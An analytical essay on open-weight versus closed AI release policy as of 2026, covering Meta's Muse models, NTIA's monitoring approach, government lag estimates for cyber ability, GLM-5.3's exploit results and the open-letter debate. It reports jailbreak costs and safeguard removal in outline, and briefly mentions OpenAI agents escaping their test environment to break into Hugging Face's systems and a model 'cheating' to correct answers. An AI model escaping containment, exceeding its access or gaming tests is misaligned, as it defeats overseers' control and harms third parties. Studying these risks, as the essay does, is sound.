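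Some of Meta's 2026 releases make the reply harder to rely on because they are for people who have no deployer. Muse Glimmer, published that August, is a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a well-equipped home computer without a network connection. In its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta strongly recommends using it as part of a system "with additional guardrails". Meta evaluated it for common uses together with filters on requests and answers. But the card's list of released files includes no filters, only the full weights, two compressed versions, an image encoder and a small helper model that speeds up text generation. Someone who downloads those files and starts chatting is therefore using something less protected than the system Meta evaluated. The difference may not matter much for a model of this size, since Meta rated its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower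 and found it weaker than larger open-weight models.

The stakes are higher for Muse Spark Open, a far larger model that Meta published in October. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model received extra safety training because its weights would be public. This training is a model-level safeguard, so fine-tuning may remove it cheaply. Meta reports that the model met its framework's thresholds for release and refers readers to the model card for details. The announcement itself gives no results for the model with its safeguards removed.

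### Closed services

The operator of a closed service decides whether its filters run, and its users can't switch them off. Meta relied on this control with the first, closed Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says the model probably reached the company's "high risk" category in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta then added several layers of protection and released Muse Spark as the model behind its own assistant. Giving credit for safeguards makes sense when Meta runs them, but much less sense once other people hold the weights. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta still keeps a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed.

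But filters that stay on may still work poorly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared the safeguards of four leading closed models. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, and FAR.AI estimated that breaking either would cost more than $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each failed for under $300, and an attack that cost $58 to find worked on Grok in every field tested.

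An attacker could thus get past the safeguards of two of the most capable closed models for roughly what it once cost to strip Llama 2's. Whether closed release is the safer choice depends on the closed model. An open-weight model also adds less marginal risk if attackers can get harmful help from a similarly capable closed model for $300 than it would if every closed service were as hard to break as the two best-protected ones.

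This baseline may not last. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known type with a known defense, so Google and xAI can repair the Gemini and Grok services. Once a service is repaired, the jailbreak stops working for everyone, whereas a copy of an open-weight model with its safeguards removed works indefinitely. FAR.AI's prices also reflect only the difficulty of finding an attack, and an attacker who has found one still risks losing the account. However, the two models that held up did so only against the attacks FAR.AI tried, and it expects skilled attackers to find others that work. The evidence favors a well-defended closed service over an open release of the same model, but it gives much less reason to prefer a badly defended service.

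### Who is responsible?

A system-level approach divides responsibility for safety among at least three parties: the model's developer, the companies that host it and the deployers who build products with it. Meta's guide makes the deployer responsible for assessing the risks of its product, for safety in any language that Meta hasn't tested, and for stopping people from using a coding product to write malware. NVIDIA, which offers Muse Glimmer on its own platform, calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" and tells deployers to test the model and add guardrails. Each of these instructions is reasonable, but a task can still go undone if all three parties expect someone else to do it.

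The law limits how much responsibility a developer can pass on. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the exemption does not cover frontier models.

In a 2024 paper, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that developers of open models state which safety practices they carry out themselves and which they delegate to downstream companies. Deployers could then see what they still had to do before putting the model in a product. The Muse Glimmer card partly does this. It lists the safety training Meta did and assigns deployers specific duties, such as protecting users under 18, but its general advice is to add guardrails "as required or appropriate", which leaves deployers to work out which guardrails they need.

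A clear list would help honest companies that overlook something, but it would not restrain a person who runs the model alone at home. That person is host, deployer and user at once, so Meta would be relying on them to apply safeguards against their own possible misuse.

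## Consultation and monitoring: the NTIA report and its test since 2024

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among many other things, it required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to recommend a US government policy on powerful open-weight models. NTIA is the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. Before making its recommendation, it had to consult companies, academics, civil society groups and others on the models' risks and benefits.

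The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to become good at them. Its examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses, such as refusal training.

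### What 332 comments can show

NTIA asked for written comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events with policy and technology experts. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), came out in July and relies largely on those comments and discussions.

A consultation is a good way to learn what people would lose under a restriction. A hospital, for example, can explain that it runs an open-weight model on its own machines to keep patient records private, which no capability test would reveal. But consultations are poor at measuring danger, because most respondents have a stake or a strong opinion, and a count of their views is weak evidence of what experts in general think. Respondents also can't describe the abilities of a model that nobody has built. The research they could cite was limited too, as the audit by Kapoor and colleagues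 had shown that year.

On the technical question, NTIA agreed with critics of open release that hostile users can fine-tune the safeguards away and that the developer cannot take the weights back. The French company Mistral AI, for example, had published one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA added that people get around the safeguards of closed models too, but it judged that open-weight models have far fewer safeguards overall. It also thought that legal takedown requests might work better against large models, which usually run in commercial data centers.

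NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* weighs three policies: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring. It found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

That favors release in practice, despite sounding neutral, because developers may keep publishing models while the evidence is inconclusive. NTIA thought the benefits justified this. They included letting poorly funded researchers work on advanced models and reducing a few large companies' control of the market.

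### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA's alternative to restriction has three steps:

1. Collect evidence. The government should encourage audits and disclosures by developers of both open and closed models, and compel them if appropriate. It should support research into what particular models can do, and maintain a set of indicators and thresholds for each kind of risk.
2. Evaluate the evidence. Officials should measure the lag between the arrival of a capability in leading closed models and its arrival in open ones. They should also develop benchmarks that would signal a need for action, and keep enough technical, legal and social-science experts in government to interpret the results.
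3. Act on the evaluation, by restricting access to models or by reducing the risk in some other way.

NTIA left the thresholds for the government to develop later. It also admitted that its report gave little insight into future releases and that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model.

This admission is awkward for a policy of watching and waiting, since nobody can recall published weights. The policy depends on the lag between closed and open-weight models. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, officials can see it and prepare before anyone can download a model that has it. The policy fails if an open-weight model gets there first, or if the lag is too short for anyone to do much.

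### What survived the change of administration

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, which left NTIA's nonbinding recommendations without the policy that had produced them. The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 was friendlier to open weights than NTIA, which had kept restrictions as a future option. The plan's section on open models focused on helping people build and use them. It treated the choice between open and closed release as the developer's, and called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models, partly so that American ones would become standard around the world.

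The monitoring partly continued under another name. The plan told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to evaluate leading models for national security risks and to assess Chinese ones. The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on June 16, 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) just 22 days later, on July 8. This work is close to the first two of NTIA's steps.

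### How long is the lag?

That July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own estimate of the lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave open and closed models the same hacking tests, matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases.

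It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A technically minded non-expert could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 would normally take someone with a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated computer networks that a model had to break into and work its way through unaided. The network AISI describes in detail has about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model generally tried it ten times.

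CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, uses an index of cyber ability to compare GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, with closed models.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
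| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

AISI summarized its results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek's model, which did worse on the simulated network than a closed model released seven months earlier. That closed model was not among the best at hacking even when it was released.

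The true lag may be shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and a serious attacker would. There are also reasons to distrust the figure altogether. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The networks also had no defenders. And AISI warned that the figure could not be used to predict whether open models would match the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen.

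### GLM-5.3

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 25 after holding them back because of the cybersecurity risk, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. On September 29, Anthropic's security researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help.

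*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the main results from two tests. In ExploitBench, the models had to build a complete exploit for known bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The other test had 100 tasks, each requiring the model to seize full control of an open-source program. GLM-5.3 completed 4 and Mythos Preview 6, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed none. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are too small to show that either is better.

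Both models failed about seven times in eight on the first test, but an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. In a less formal trial, a researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a webpage that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues also report that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, but few attackers would need to pay it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused nothing when the security company Irregular tested it as Z.AI had released it.

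Irregular's test matters because Anthropic competes with Z.AI. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 realistic multistage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate Irregular test, researchers planted bugs in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model drew on code it had memorized in about 80% of the successful runs they examined, so it may be worse at finding flaws in unfamiliar software than such tests suggest. Irregular had seen the same behavior in closed models.

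By Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, the company said GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, it said GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The ExploitBench scores are much higher than Anthropic's success rates, probably because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress toward an exploit. Z.AI also said it had added protections, and argued that defenders everywhere should have access to such tools.

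A comparison with Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, shows the speed of the change most clearly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a joint US and UK evaluation that July. Kimi K3 achieved the most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution, on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. Anthropic's figures imply that GLM-5.3 achieved it on about 5 of the 41. The testers differed, and the set-ups may have too, but GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up with the best closed model of April while remaining well behind those of the summer.

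### Does the 2024 verdict still hold?

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open weights added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had other tools and defenders had the same ones. The argument about existing tools is out of date. A fuzzer can make a program crash, but it can't turn the crash into a working browser attack unattended.

It is less clear how much GLM-5.3 adds compared with closed models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that it significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but they compared it with Anthropic's own well-defended models. If attackers could get the same help from one of the closed services that FAR.AI jailbroke cheaply, the release adds less than that comparison implies.

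There is also little sign yet of actual harm. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and newsletter writer, pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does, a little, but six weeks is a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack and for others to discover it and trace it to a particular model. Developers also have no record of how their models are used on private machines. Even if GLM-5.3 were harmful, it is quite possible that no attack would have been publicly attributed to it yet.

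One assumption behind the 2024 verdict, that defenders have better tools than attackers, still holds. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders in April, between four and five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But someone then has to write a patch for each flaw, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. A few months may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but not for hospital or factory equipment that nobody has updated in years.

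Some security specialists have concluded that governments should stop trying to keep these abilities from attackers. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organizations to strengthen their defenses. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes them to believe that the abilities can no longer be limited to well-meaning users. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also wants to move past the focus on denying access, though he expects attackers to secretly use open-weight models to find unknown flaws. He led AI security work at Meta and has since co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

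By NTIA's reasoning, the monitoring worked, because the dangerous ability appeared first in a closed model and the testing bodies were measuring the lag. The last step, restricting publication, was the weak one. A US restriction on publishing weights would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing GLM-5.3, so defenders were left to patch what they could in the time they had.

### The letter and the reply

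The political argument began before GLM-5.3 existed. In July 2026 Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on the output of another). Some officials were reportedly also considering barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

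On July 24, 2026, a group led by the chipmaker Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first 25 signatories, and PPC Land counted 77 within days. Google and OpenAI also signed.

Most of the letter is about competition. Its signatories say that open weights let small firms and universities use advanced AI cheaply, put pressure on prices, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. AISI's test costs support the claim about price. One run through its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But criminals benefit from low prices too, and none of the benefits in the letter is relevant to how much risk a release adds.

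The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, that outside researchers can examine and improve open weights, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The letter contains no measurements to support any of these claims. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating illustrated the last one that summer, when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

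Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27. He agreed with Anthropic's critics about much of the competition case, and thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would be useless against misuse, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to attack anyone. He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that wide access could help attackers more, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years.

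He instead proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Both sides would profit from the policies they favor. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Meta and Mistral publish such models, Hugging Face hosts them, and the investors among the signatories back companies that build on them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) put its value at $965 billion in May, ahead of a stock market listing. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. In response, Amodei proposes exempting less capable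 models, such as those from startups and universities. This would spare small developers but not a well-funded rival that publishes a model as good as Anthropic's.

Testing before release would supply the evidence that NTIA lacked in 2024. But Amodei did not say what result should block a release, just as NTIA had left its thresholds for later. He also did not say whether testers should examine models with their safeguards on or removed. If they test closed models with safeguards on and open-weight models with safeguards removed, the same rule could allow a closed model and block an equally capable open-weight one, whose developer would object that the rule amounts to a ban.

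Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China has its own reasons to fear them. Cooperation against cyberattacks is harder because governments want to be able to carry them out themselves. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Saxe predicted that states would further train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi to turn them into cyber weapons.
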